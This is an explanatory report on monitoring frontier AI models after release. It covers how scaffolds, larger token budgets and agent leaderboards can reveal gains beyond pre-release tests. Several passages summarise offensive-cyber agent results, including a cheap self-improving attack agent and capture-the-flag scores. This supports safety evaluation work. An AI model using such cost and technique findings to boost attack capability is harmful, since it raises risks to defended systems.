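# Monitoring AI models after release: benchmark leaderboards, public channels, usage data and threat-intelligence sharing

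## Why a safety assessment made before release goes out of date

Developers of the most capable AI models test them for dangerous abilities before release and use the results to decide what safeguards the release needs. A released model stays in use for months or longer, and people get better at using it. They write better instructions, connect the model to more tools, build programs that carry it through long tasks, or pay for more computation on each problem. The model may then succeed at tasks it failed in the developer's tests, even though the model itself hasn't changed. Post-deployment monitoring means noticing such improvements and retesting the model when they matter.

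### What a dangerous-capability evaluation measures

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model can do something that would help cause severe harm. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists the usual subjects: cyberattack; knowledge of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; manipulation; deception; AI research; and action without human control. *FUSE* (2026), a proposed framework for such evaluations, treats them as separate from general safety testing. A general test might check whether a chatbot refuses a harmful request, while a dangerous-capability evaluation measures how much the model could help if it complied. Some evaluators therefore use a "helpful-only" version of the model, which lacks the usual refusals.

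*Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, describes the kinds of tests the institute uses. Some are sets of questions that software grades against experts' marking schemes. Others are agent tasks, in which the model uses tools to work through many steps. In a common type, the model is scored on finding a string of characters, the "flag", hidden in a target computer system. Specialists also probe models by hand, and in "uplift" studies researchers compare people who have the model's help with people who have only existing tools such as internet search. Developers then compare the results with capability thresholds, the levels of dangerous ability at which they have said they will require stronger safeguards.

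A model's score depends a good deal on the testers. Elicitation means getting a model to show the most it can do. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* lists techniques for this: prompting the model to split up a task, giving it access to a command line or the internet, generating several answers and keeping the best, or having several copies of the model criticise one another. Testers often build these techniques into a scaffold, also called a harness. A language model on its own takes in text and returns text. The scaffold turns it into an agent by running the commands it writes, feeding the results back to it, keeping a record of what has happened and repeating the cycle until the task ends.

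If elicitation is done badly or incompletely, the model scores below what it can do, which is called under-elicitation. AISI wrote that it had "a long way to go" before it could claim that its own methods came close to the best results a well-motivated actor could get. Scores can also be too high if testers tune their techniques on the same tasks they later use for the test, so AISI keeps the two sets of tasks separate.

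An evaluation result therefore applies to a model used with a particular set of techniques. Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *Frontier AI Regulation*, compared a model to a carpenter, whose abilities vary with the tools she has. Gringras and Salahshoor (2026), in *Frontier Lag*, went further, arguing that a capability claim that leaves out the elicitation is only a claim about a testing configuration. They examined 18,574 academic papers that evaluate language models. Of the papers they could read in full, 18.4% stated when the evaluation took place, and of the full-text articles on reasoning models, only 21.2% disclosed whether the reasoning mode was on. These papers are studies in fields such as medicine, law and education, not developers' safety tests, but readers of a safety report with the same omissions could not tell which later techniques the result leaves out.

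Assessments also mostly err by underestimating what a model can do. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, argue that tests can set a lower bound on a model's abilities but not an upper one. If the model completes a task, it has the ability. If it fails, the cause may be the model or the testers, and no principled method exists for telling whether the testers elicited everything the model can do. Their example is GPT-4 Turbo, which went from exploiting 5% of the flaws in one cybersecurity test to 71% with a new scaffold. They make an exception for misuse by people, where testers need only find whatever attackers could find, so a test can be informative if the testers are better at elicitation than the attackers. But testers who meet that condition at the time of the test may not meet it later, because next year's attackers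 will have another year of published techniques to draw on.

The problem might fade if newer models needed less help from scaffolds. Barnett and Thiergart thought this possible, since developers may train future models directly for agent work, but they called the prediction very uncertain. Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, tested a similar idea by running five models through the same general-assistant tasks with three different scaffolds. On the harder tasks, the strongest Anthropic model gained the most from the more structured scaffolds, with a spread of up to 28 percentage points, although Starace had predicted that the strongest models would be the least sensitive to the choice of scaffold. One scaffold had a different set of tools, which makes comparisons with it less clear, and all the models ran with reasoning switched off. Even so, the result gives developers little reason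 to assume that test results will stay valid for longer as models improve.

### What can change after release

A model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, can change after release. A developer may update the model or let customers fine-tune it on their own data. Future models may also learn continually from use. Today's models mostly do not, because learning new tasks tends to damage performance on old ones, an effect called catastrophic forgetting (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, *Position*, 2026). If someone solves that problem, a model that was safe when tested could become unsafe because a malicious user feeds it poisoned data or because it accidentally unlearns its safety training.

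Outsiders cannot always tell what has changed in a released model. SecureBio regularly runs a benchmark of 542 biology prompts on released models. Its *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) shows mostly flat scores for models from ten developers over October and early November, but one Anthropic model went from answering about 37% of the benign prompts to about 57%. The benchmark measures refusals, not ability, and outsiders cannot tell from its scores whether a company altered the weights or another part of the system.

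New techniques can improve what a model does while its weights stay fixed. Goemans and colleagues call these improvements non-model gains. Inference gain comes from spending more computation when the model runs. Systems gain comes from tools, elaborate prompting and scaffolds. Asset gain comes from combining the model with something its developer and testers did not have, such as classified data or specialised hardware. Most of these techniques cost little compared with training a model, and once people know how to build a scaffold, others can freely copy it. Light fine-tuning does not fit neatly into this scheme because it alters weights, but Anderljung and colleagues list it with prompting and tool use as a way to unlock new abilities after release.

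A safety assessment can also go out of date when a model's users or the settings they use it in change. OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 as a preview for "trusted partners", at the US government's request, and opened it to the public on July 9, 2026 (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #77*). A risk assessment that holds for a few vetted organisations may not hold for everyone. Less visibly, a company may give a deployed system new tools or responsibilities after the first evaluation, which leaves the earlier findings incomplete (*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, 2026). For such reasons, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that understanding a system's risk in practice requires looking at real deployments, including how different users interact with it.

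In practice, these changes can happen together. Goemans and colleagues cite a Chinese state-sponsored group that built a complex scaffold on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in autumn 2025, which combined new users with a new technique. The proposals for monitoring after release deal mainly with techniques. This focus makes sense because a developer that hosts its own model knows when it updates the weights and sets the terms of access, but other people build new scaffolds on their own computers and may never tell the developer.

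The underlying model may well limit what any scaffold can achieve, but the developer's tests before release did not measure that limit. Goemans and colleagues consider the objection that such a limit makes later gains from scaffolding unimportant. They partly agree, since many of the best-known gains came from systems built on models at or near the frontier. But they argue that cheap techniques let more people reach a dangerous result, even if the most that anyone can achieve stays the same.

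### How the proposal developed

A 2023 paper by Anderljung and 23 colleagues, from universities, think tanks and companies including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, proposed safety standards that include monitoring models after release. Under these standards, developers should keep up with new enhancement techniques by watching what users build on their models and following publications about new methods. They should also repeat a lightweight version of the risk assessment at regular intervals, "e.g., every 3 months", and before any large update. If a model's risk level has changed, the developer should promptly adjust its safeguards, and it should keep the ability to withdraw the model at short notice. The paper cites a survey of 51 experts in which 97% agreed that leading laboratories should keep evaluating models for dangerous capabilities after deployment.

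The paper was less strict about models with no discovered severe risks but notable uncertainty about future enhancements. It suggested monitoring such a model carefully for a period such as 12 months, after which the model could count as posing no severe risk if no clear evidence of one had turned up. This is hard to reconcile with the quarterly reviews, because people will keep inventing enhancement techniques after the first year.

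*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) describes a safety case as a step-by-step argument, backed by evidence, that the risk from a system is acceptable in the particular setting where people will use it. The method spread through industries such as energy and transport after accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s cast doubt on the older practice of checking a design against fixed rules. A safety case has to state its objectives, arguments and evidence, and the scope within which it holds, and the reader starts by assuming that the system is unsafe. Critics say that safety cases can give false assurance, and Buhl and colleagues concede that there is little empirical evidence of how well they work.

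The scope of a safety case depends partly on time. Buhl and colleagues sketch an illustrative case with a buffer for one year of expected improvement from scaffolding and prompting. Once the buffer is used up, the developer must prepare a new case. But the buffer is a forecast, and improvements may use it up in four months or barely reduce it in eighteen, so someone has to keep monitoring to know how much is left.

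*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) works out what this could look like for cyberattacks. Its template is an inability argument, which aims to show that the model could not do serious harm even without safeguards. The argument starts from the claim that the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk, then picks out specific scenarios. In one, the model raises a "technical non-expert" to the level of a "cybersecurity apprentice" at finding and exploiting flaws in critical infrastructure. Capture-the-flag tasks stand in for this scenario and form the basis of a test, on which the score should be lower than the apprentice's. Monitoring appears at two places in the argument.

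One claim is that the testers did not under-elicit the model. As evidence, the template proposes that testers continuously watch code repositories, preprint servers and the leaderboards of agent benchmarks, which rank models and their scaffolds by score. The testers can then show that they kept up with the best techniques people have used on similar models already in use. According to the template, this view is always imperfect because some actors have reasons to keep their improvements to themselves, so it uses conservative thresholds to allow for what the testers miss.

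The other place concerns new kinds of attack, which testers cannot write tasks for because they have not imagined them. Evidence about these attacks has to be gathered after release, so the developer monitors the model's use and the wider threat landscape. It also joins platforms where organisations share threat intelligence, which is information about attackers, their methods and the traces they leave. Protocols for revising the safety case and for handling emergencies support this monitoring. The template also lists two ways this approach could fail. Harm could occur before monitoring detects it, particularly with models that anyone can download, and a developer has strong commercial reasons not to shut down a product.

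In June 2026 Goemans and colleagues wrote that evaluations "could become continuous", with developers re-assessing deployed models as new techniques emerge. The sources of warning are largely the same as in 2024: agent leaderboards, public channels (now including X and Reddit), third parties that monitor downstream use, and threat-intelligence platforms. The proposal takes up one short paragraph and an item in the closing recommendations, which says developers "may consider" it. It is more an outline than a procedure, and rules for the period after release, including the EU's Code of Practice, are only beginning to develop.

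The purpose of leaderboard monitoring changed between the two papers. In 2024, testers looked at other people's models before release so that they could test a new one properly. In 2026, developers look after release for news about a model that customers already use. A tester who overlooks a known technique can correct the mistake by adding it to the test, but a developer who learns of a new technique may have made no mistake. The 2024 template says that elicitation should ideally continue until there are "no known approaches" that would predictably bring large improvements. A test that meets this standard in November can fall short of it in March if a new technique appears in between. The developer then has to decide whether to reopen a decision that customers and revenue already depend on, and this problem recurs for as long as the model stays in service.

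### From signal to response

Together, the three papers imply a loop of five steps: signal, check, decision to re-test, new test and response. Suppose a researcher publishes a scaffold that helps a released model do far better than before on Cybench, a benchmark of capture-the-flag tasks. The publication is the signal, though a forum post, an odd pattern in the model's use or a warning from another company could also be one.

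The developer then checks whether the improvement is real, whether it comes from the scaffold or a quirk of the benchmark, and whether it bears on a dangerous ability. If it does, the developer decides whether the gain is large enough to threaten the safety margin, which is the gap it left between the original result and the capability threshold. If so, the developer repeats the original dangerous-capability evaluation with the new scaffold, because a benchmark score cannot replace that evaluation. Depending on the result, the developer may simply record it, tighten safeguards or withdraw the model. If the model stays in service, the new result becomes the baseline for judging the next signal.

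## How much new techniques add to an unchanged model

Monitoring after release is worthwhile only if new techniques can make an unchanged model much more capable. Most safety margins would cover a gain of a few benchmark points, but not one as large as the step between model generations. The gains measured so far vary widely with the kind of technique, the task and the effort that went into the original test.

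### Inference, systems and asset gain

Language models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each token requires computation. Inference gain can come from using extra tokens on one long line of work or on many separate attempts. Goemans and colleagues trace its importance to OpenAI's o1 models of late 2024. Extra run-time computation had improved earlier models' results only a little, but reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful outputs, made models better at using it.

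One example is recursive self-aggregation, in which a model writes a pool of candidate solutions, merges groups of them into better ones and repeats the process. With this technique, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, an open-weight model with four billion parameters, performed on par with larger reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3-mini. This matters for safety because a developer cannot add safeguards to a copy that someone has already downloaded, as it could to a model it hosts.

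Google DeepMind's Big Sleep, an example of systems gain, connects a language model to tools for finding software flaws, including a code browser and a debugger. It was the first language-model agent to discover a zero-day, a flaw that the software's makers do not yet know about. Most products built on language models are much simpler, and Goemans and colleagues accept that standard tools and prompts do not change the safety assessment of the underlying model. They expect such simple additions to help less as models improve, but think complex systems with many steps and tools may help more.

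A model that reasons well about software or biology may still lack particular facts. If a government supplied those facts from a list of undisclosed software flaws or from unpublished data on pathogens, the improvement would be an asset gain. Outsiders can hardly estimate this gain because the assets are secret. But few organisations hold such assets, so far fewer people can get this gain than can get the gain from buying more tokens.

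In practice the gains combine. A system for finding software flaws might recognise a weakness with its tools and use a large token budget to search many programs for it.

### Training compute as a common unit

Comparing techniques is hard because they help with different tasks. Ten extra points on a mathematics test may be a bigger or a smaller achievement than ten on a test of general knowledge. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, proposed converting every improvement into the additional training computation that would have produced it. They called the result the compute-equivalent gain and defined it in four steps:

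1. Measure the performance *p* of a model trained with an amount of computation *C*, without the technique.
2. Measure the performance *p\** of a model trained with the same *C*, with the technique.
3. Estimate the training computation *C′* that a model without the technique would need to reach *p\**.
4. Divide *C′* by *C*.

The definition assumes efficient training throughout, so that *C* is the least computation that could have reached *p*.

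Chain-of-thought prompting, which asks a model to reason step by step, shows how the calculation works. Google trained PaLM models of several sizes, including 62 billion and 540 billion parameters, on 780 billion tokens each. A common approximation puts training computation at six operations per parameter per token, which gives *C* ≈ 6 × 62 billion × 780 billion ≈ 2.9 × 10²³ operations for the smaller model and *C′* ≈ 2.5 × 10²⁴ for the larger. On GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems, the smaller model with chain-of-thought prompting outperformed the larger one without it. The gain was therefore at least *C′*/*C*, or about 9.

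Davidson and colleagues analysed 14 techniques for improving an existing model. Most of those they could quantify improved performance as much as a more than fivefold increase in training computation would, and some as much as a more than twentyfold increase. Fine-tuning a model to use a technique typically took less than 1% of the computation used in the original training, and sometimes less than 0.01%. Some techniques required no extra computation to run the model, while others increased it a hundredfold or more. On a programming benchmark, GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4 with a simple prompt when GPT-3.5 was placed in a scaffold that searched through many possible solutions. The scaffold used about 80 times as much run-time computation, and Davidson and colleagues estimated that its benefit was equivalent to a more than tenfold increase in training computation.

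These findings are now mostly of historical interest. Developers now build several of the techniques, including step-by-step reasoning and fine-tuning on instructions, into their models, so these techniques no longer add much to a new one. The estimates were also rough, because Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments and relied on results from the papers that introduced the techniques. The inventors of a technique have reasons to choose benchmarks that favor it. Even the PaLM estimate is probably too high, because Google had trained the largest model on too little data for its size, which made it easier to beat. Davidson and colleagues found smaller gains when they repeated the calculation with newer models.

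Some of the largest figures deserve particular caution. Goemans and colleagues cite this study by Davidson and colleagues for the claim that specialised data can equal a thousandfold increase in training computation. The study's estimates for fine-tuning on one collection of scientific papers ranged from 5 to 1,700 times, depending on the benchmark. Davidson and colleagues called some of these estimates "implausibly high" and suspected that their formula did not fit. The collection was also not secret, so the estimates are weak evidence of what a government's restricted data could add.

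The method also works badly for scaffolds, the technique a monitoring team most needs to assess. A bare language model cannot browse the web or run a program, so no amount of training computation would let it match an agent that can. Davidson and colleagues could not calculate a gain for most of the scaffolds they reviewed, and they recommended comparing scaffolds on the same agent benchmark instead.

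### Larger run-time budgets

More recent experiments hold the model fixed and change the conditions around it. In March 2026, AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reported tests it ran with the security company Irregular. AISI allowed models up to 50 million tokens per attempt on its private cybersecurity tasks, and recent models made productive use of 10 to 50 times the usual budget. Each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of points to the success rate. About 8% of the tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens, so a test capped at 10 million would have recorded those tasks as beyond the models' abilities.

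At the 50-million limit, an attempt cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. Testing is expensive only because evaluators need many tasks and repeated attempts to estimate a success rate. An attacker with one target doesn't need that estimate and can afford a budget that a tester might consider excessive. Token prices also tend to fall, so more people can become able to afford a dangerous result even without a new technique.

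A small token budget distorts results most on long tasks, because it runs out before the model can finish them. AISI's *More compute, more capability* compares the fewest tokens any model needed for a task with the time a skilled person would take. A task that takes a person an hour takes an agent millions of tokens, and a week-long task takes billions. AISI measures the effect of the budget with an 80% time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes four times out of five. For the strongest models it tested on cybersecurity tasks, increasing the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens raised the horizon from roughly 2 hours to 14.

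Cybersecurity may be unusually favourable to this approach, since an agent can check whether an attempt has worked. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, used one simple scaffold and large budgets on seven benchmarks, with up to 12 models released between April 2025 and April 2026. All ten models that took the capture-the-flag tasks were still improving at 50 million tokens. On the five benchmarks outside cybersecurity, the gain over the budgets that evaluators usually allow was uneven:

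| Benchmark | Subject | Usual budget (tokens) | Budget tested (tokens) | Average gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert knowledge | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath | Advanced mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench | Command-line tasks | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Software engineering | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
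| HealthBench | Medicine | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The two largest averages combine widely different results, and the FrontierMath figure is based on only 12 tasks. The small gains in software engineering also need careful interpretation. AISI reports an improvement of about 25% on the same two software benchmarks when the budget rises from 1 million to 10 million tokens, but the usual budgets in the table already include most of that improvement. A developer that tests with a large budget therefore leaves less room for users to improve the model's results after release by spending more.

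On HealthBench, by contrast, every model levelled off within the usual small budget, perhaps because a model answering a medical question has no way to check its answer. But splitting the largest budget into ten separate attempts and counting the best one raised the success rate from 50% to 78%. This scoring suits cases where an attacker can tell which attempt succeeded, but it overstates the performance of a model whose user has to pick the right answer without help.

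McFadyen and colleagues also found that newer models gained more from large budgets than older ones did. The newer models solved harder tasks, and did so more consistently, but gained less from making many separate attempts. If that pattern continues, a test with a fixed budget will underestimate each new generation by more than the last. McFadyen and colleagues call their results a conservative lower bound because they used no scaffold designed for a particular benchmark.

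Attackers can also use computation to improve the agent itself. In *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) assumed an attacker with eight hours on one high-end graphics processor, at a cost of less than $36, and no help from outside experts or stronger models. The attacker started with an open-weight model, Qwen2.5-32B-Coder-Instruct, and a published scaffold. The researchers tried five kinds of improvement: repeated attempts, longer attempts, prompts that the model revised after each failure, a scaffold that the model redesigned, and fine-tuning on the model's own successes, which was the only method that changed the weights.

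The original agent solved 58% of the test tasks in a single attempt. The best method, revising the prompt after each failure, raised performance by more than 40% in relative terms within the budget, which implies a success rate above 80%. It outperformed simply trying again. But the improved figure counts a task as solved if any of several attempts succeeds, so part of the gain comes from allowing more attempts. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that this is realistic only when an attacker can start afresh, for example when studying a copy of a program on their own computer. A live system may lock an account after a few failures, and they found smaller gains in that setting. The tasks came from a competition for high-school students, so the experiment shows that an agent can improve on a small budget, but not that it could attack a well-defended target.

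### Different scaffolds around the same model

The evidence on scaffolds is less consistent. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares the strongest model in a minimal scaffold with the strongest agent built by outsiders on SWE-bench, a benchmark of software engineering tasks. The difference peaked in late 2024, when the best scaffolds raised the average success rate by almost 40%, and then narrowed. AISI could not determine whether scaffolds had become less useful, the benchmark had become too easy, or builders had not yet caught up with the newest models.

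The choice of scaffold still mattered afterwards. *Why benchmarking is hard*, by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reports that switching scaffolds changed scores on a version of the same benchmark by up to 11% for GPT-5 and 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking. Epoch AI concluded that scaffolds matter most for weaker models. This conflicts with Starace, where the strongest Anthropic model gained the most on harder tasks, so a developer cannot safely assume that the scaffold won't affect a model's score, whether the model is weak or strong.

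Other tests have found almost no effect. In *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026), METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, compared its own general scaffolds with these two commercial coding agents. Anthropic and OpenAI had optimised the agents for their own models, but neither agent did much better than METR's scaffolds. The researcher repeatedly resampled the results to see how far chance could explain them. Claude Code beat METR's simple loop for Opus 4.5 in 50.7% of the samples, and Codex beat METR's scaffold for GPT-5 in only 14.5%. Quadrupling the token budget for Claude Code barely changed its result. One possible reason the agents did not do better is that people normally correct them as they work, while METR's tasks allow no human help.

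Later comparisons of coding scaffolds point the same way:

- *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (2026) found differences of at most 8 percentage points in success rates, and most were too small to distinguish from chance. The number of tokens per solved task differed by up to 40 times.
- *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) ran seven models in three scaffolds. Each scaffold came first with at least one model, and on average no scaffold was better than another.
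- *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) moved four models from a minimal scaffold to three alternatives and found no improvement in the success rate for any model.

These results suggest that a developer is less likely to be surprised when a customer swaps one popular coding agent for another. They are weaker evidence about a specialist who designs a scaffold for a single dangerous task, because the comparisons used similar general-purpose programs. An average can also hide the one combination that works, and a monitoring team has to worry about the best pairing that anyone finds. *What Does a Harness Buy?* did find real effects for particular pairings of model and scaffold, and the same scaffold sometimes helped one model and hurt another.

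*Towards Cybersecurity SuperIntelligence (CSI)* (2026) comes closer to that case. It ran several scaffolds with the same model on 33 tasks from Cybench. The best single scaffold solved 15 tasks, and a system that let different scaffolds share their findings solved 19. Four tasks is a small difference, and running several scaffolds takes more computation than running one, so some of the improvement may be inference gain. Still, four scaffolds working separately solved only 17 tasks between them, two fewer than when they shared findings. A test with any one of these scaffolds would have underestimated what the model could do.

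### Whether the base model is the real limit

These experiments are also relevant to the objection that the base model limits what any technique can achieve. If it does, a developer could concentrate on testing each new model well and worry less about what people build later. Much of the evidence supports the idea of such a limit. Older models gained less from large token budgets, and on The Last Ones, a simulated cyberattack that would take an expert about 20 hours, Claude Sonnet 4.5's performance plateaued at a low level no matter how many tokens it had.

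That conclusion does not follow, though, because the budget experiments show that an ordinary test can greatly underestimate what a model can do. The gap appears to be largest for the newest models, which are also the closest to a dangerous threshold. According to AISI, even the newest and strongest models in a minimal scaffold historically scored lower on SWE-bench than the best agents built on the previous generation. For a time, then, a good scaffold raised scores at least as much as a new generation of models did.

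The low costs that AISI and Wei and colleagues measured also support the reply from Goemans and colleagues that cheap techniques let more people reach a dangerous result, even if they don't raise the limit of what a model can do. Such a result doesn't necessarily lead to serious harm, because the cheapest demonstrations involve modest tasks, and an attacker also needs access to a target and the skill to exploit a success. But the reply does mean that, besides the highest score a model can reach, a developer should measure how much money and expertise a given score requires, which few of these experiments report.

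### Which gains developers can forecast

Developers would need less monitoring if they could predict the capability overhang, the gap between what a model did in tests and what it could do with better techniques. Goemans and colleagues think prediction is most promising for inference gain, because performance often follows a regular curve as the budget grows. AISI gives the example of a hypothetical model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% of the time with 50 million. That 25-fold increase is about 4.6 doublings, so each doubling adds roughly 5.4 percentage points on average. If the trend continued, a budget of 100 million tokens would bring the success rate to about 35%, and the developer could allow for that before release.

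The share of tasks a model solves over repeated attempts can follow a similar pattern. Wei and colleagues cite earlier work in which the share solved after *k* attempts is roughly exp(*ak*⁻ᵇ), where *a* is negative and *b* positive, so it approaches 100% in ever smaller steps as *k* grows. Developers can fit either curve to cheap tests and extend it, and AISI is developing methods for this.

However, an extrapolation may fail at the point where a developer needs it. Success rates cannot rise for ever. Some curves flatten early because the model is stuck, and others because the scaffold handles long tasks badly, in which case a better scaffold would make them rise again. AISI's estimate of progress also depended on the token budget. For models released over the previous year, the time horizon on cybersecurity tasks grew about 60% faster with a budget of 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million,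 so a forecast based on the smaller budget would have been too low.

There is no comparable curve for scaffolds. Extending the SWE-bench trend from late 2024 would have predicted a growing advantage for specialised scaffolds, but the advantage shrank. Davidson and colleagues suggested tracking how the value of the best techniques changes over time, which could help developers decide how large a safety margin to leave. Developers still could not predict when somebody will find an unusually good scaffold or which model it will suit, so they have to look for such scaffolds as people publish them.

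Goemans and colleagues doubt that researchers can establish the present level of asset gain, let alone predict a future one. Holders of secret data or equipment are also unlikely to publish their results. A developer can work with national security authorities to build tests around such assets, but what it learns from one agency's assets may not apply to another's.

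## Using agent benchmark leaderboards to spot new techniques

Agent leaderboards are a convenient place to start looking for new scaffolds, because people who build a better agent often submit it to a public ranking, where others have already attempted the same tasks. A monitoring team wants to know whether someone has got more out of a model than the developer did in its own tests, though most organisers built their leaderboards to find the best model.

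### Five benchmarks and where they stand

GAIA tests general assistants on 466 questions that require web browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. Each question has one short correct answer, and software checks the agent's answer against it. Steel, a company that tracks agent benchmarks, notes that the organisers withhold 300 of the answers for the official ranking. An entry on GAIA's official board names the agent, the models inside it and the date, and gives a score for each of three difficulty levels. Submitters may leave out the agent's reasoning, and the organisers list the best run instead of an average. The top score, 93.4%, dates from June 2026. GAIA is a weak stand-in for a dangerous ability, because it mainly indicates whether a model could gather information and carry out a plan without human help.

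*AgentBench* (2023) covers more kinds of work. It tests agents in eight environments, including a Linux system, a database, an online shop and a card game, and has 1,360 test items by the count in *Datasets for Large Language Models* (2024). For the Linux system and the database, the score is the share of tasks the agent completes, while some other environments use different measures, such as progress through a game. The benchmark has some relevance to cyberattacks because attackers also need to operate servers and query databases, but the tasks themselves are harmless administration. *AgentBench* tested 27 models and set up its own leaderboard. Researchers still use the tasks, as in *What Do Agents Learn from Trajectory-SFT* (2026). However, the best result that Steel listed in July 2026, 70.4%, came from further training a small open-weight model, so a developer that keeps its weights private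 learns little from it about new scaffolds.

SWE-bench gives an agent a real bug report or feature request from an open-source project and asks for a change to the code, which is graded with the project's own tests. The full set has 2,294 tasks from 12 Python projects, but most people use SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 that human reviewers selected as clear and solvable. The SWE-bench team runs two rankings for Verified. One accepts any system, including those that write several solutions and review them. The other, Bash Only, runs every model in the same small scaffold, mini-SWE-agent, and the team gives each change to the set-up a version number. A mark shows which runs the team performed or checked itself. Software skill contributes to both cyberattacks and automated AI research, though fixing reported bugs is a fairly different task from either.

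SWE-bench Verified no longer separates the best models. Willison (2026), in *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update*, noted that the SWE-bench team rarely updated the official leaderboard, although it had just completed a full run on current models. Four days later OpenAI, which had helped create the Verified set, announced in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) that it would stop relying on the benchmark, partly because models had seen the tasks in training. The top score on Vals AI's independent ranking, *SWE-bench Verified*, had reached 97.0% by September 2026, and Vals AI then stopped adding new models.

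*MLE-bench* (Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) comes closest to testing automated AI research. It uses 75 past competitions from Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the most accurate predictive model. An agent has 24 hours and one graphics processor for each competition. It earns a bronze, silver or gold medal if its result would have ranked high enough among the human entrants, and the main score is the share of attempts that earn any medal. Chan and colleagues, who worked at OpenAI, suggested using the benchmark to measure the autonomy thresholds in the safety frameworks of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They also ask entrants to report the model, scaffold, hardware, running time, internet access and any solutions included in the prompt, which is most of what a monitoring team needs to know.

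The best agent in 2024 won medals in 16.9% of MLE-bench's 75 competitions. Researchers still compared their agents with the public leaderboard in June 2026, when *EurekAgent* (2026) reported medals in six of seven competitions. But those seven came from the 22 simplest, and the agent ran only once on each, so the result is weak evidence of how well it would do on all 75.

*Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) is the most direct proxy for a dangerous ability. It consists of 40 capture-the-flag tasks from four professional-level competitions. An agent scores 1 if it finds the flag and 0 otherwise, with an optional mode that gives partial credit for intermediate steps. The fastest human teams took between 2 minutes and almost 25 hours per task. In 2024, models working without hints solved no task that had taken those teams longer than 11 minutes. By April 2026, both Claude Opus 4.6 and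 Claude Mythos Preview had scored 100% in Anthropic's tests, and Anthropic considered the benchmark saturated, meaning that scores could rise no further. That same month, TakeOverBench, a site that tracks dangerous capabilities, still listed 55% as the top Cybench score and showed no updates for six months, so a developer relying on that listing would have badly underestimated what models could do.

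None of the five benchmarks covers biology, chemistry or manipulation. Leaderboards are therefore more useful for monitoring models' ability to carry out cyberattacks and AI research than for monitoring the other dangers that developers test for.

### Successor benchmarks

For a while, SWE-Bench Pro looked like the natural replacement for SWE-bench Verified. According to Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro* page, it has 1,865 longer tasks from 41 codebases. Of these, 731 are public, 276 come from private company code, and Scale holds back the rest for later analysis. A solution counts only if it passes the new tests without breaking any old ones. The best score on the public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July 2026, OpenAI estimated in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that about 30% of the tasks were broken, and it withdrew its recommendation to use the benchmark.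 Scale has since issued a second version, but scores on it have little room to rise. Scale Labs lists Claude Opus 5 at 99.4% on the full set and 98.0% on a harder subset.

The old Pro board contains a good example of what a monitoring team should look for. Scale first reported GPT-5 at 23.3% and later listed it at 41.8% with high reasoning effort. According to a note on the board, some runs had a cost limit and a maximum of 50 turns, while the others had no cost limit and up to 250 turns. Much of the 18-point rise in the same model's score therefore probably came from looser limits and more reasoning. Those settings may not explain the whole rise, because Scale AI's *SWE-Bench Pro* project page lists GPT-5 at 36.3% with the same reasoning setting and stated limits as the 41.8% result.

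Several newer benchmarks still leave room for improvement:

| Benchmark | What the agent does | Best listed score | Model and scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE Atlas, test writing | Writes tests for existing software | 67.0% | Fable 5.1 in Claude Code |
| SWE Atlas, refactoring | Reorganises code without changing what it does | 59.1% | GPT-6 Astra in Codex |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | Writes changes that a project's maintainers would accept | 45.5% | Claude Opus 5.5, scaffold not listed |
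| Real-SWE | Works on private company code | 38.8% | Fable 5.1 in Claude Code |
| CyScenarioBench | Plans and completes multi-stage attacks | 36.7% | Claude Mythos 5, scaffold not listed |

The SWE Atlas scores come from Scale Labs. The FrontierCode figure comes from *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) by Cognition, which sells a coding agent and so has a commercial interest in how people measure such agents. Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) reports 640 runs but on only ten tasks, so one unusual task can shift the ranking. The CyScenarioBench score comes from a tally by Doroshenko and dates from June 2026, so newer models may well have passed it.

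In cybersecurity, CyberGym replaced Cybench and has since become saturated too. It has 1,507 tasks based on flaws in real software. In the version most companies report, an agent receives a description of a known flaw and has to trigger it. *Graduating from CyberGym Level 1*, by the security company depthfirst, reports that the best score rose from about 20% at the launch in June 2025 to above 90% by August 2026. Some of the remaining failures come from faults in the test. The research group behind CyberGym has also published CyberGym-E2E, where the agent must find a flaw, prove that it exists and repair it.

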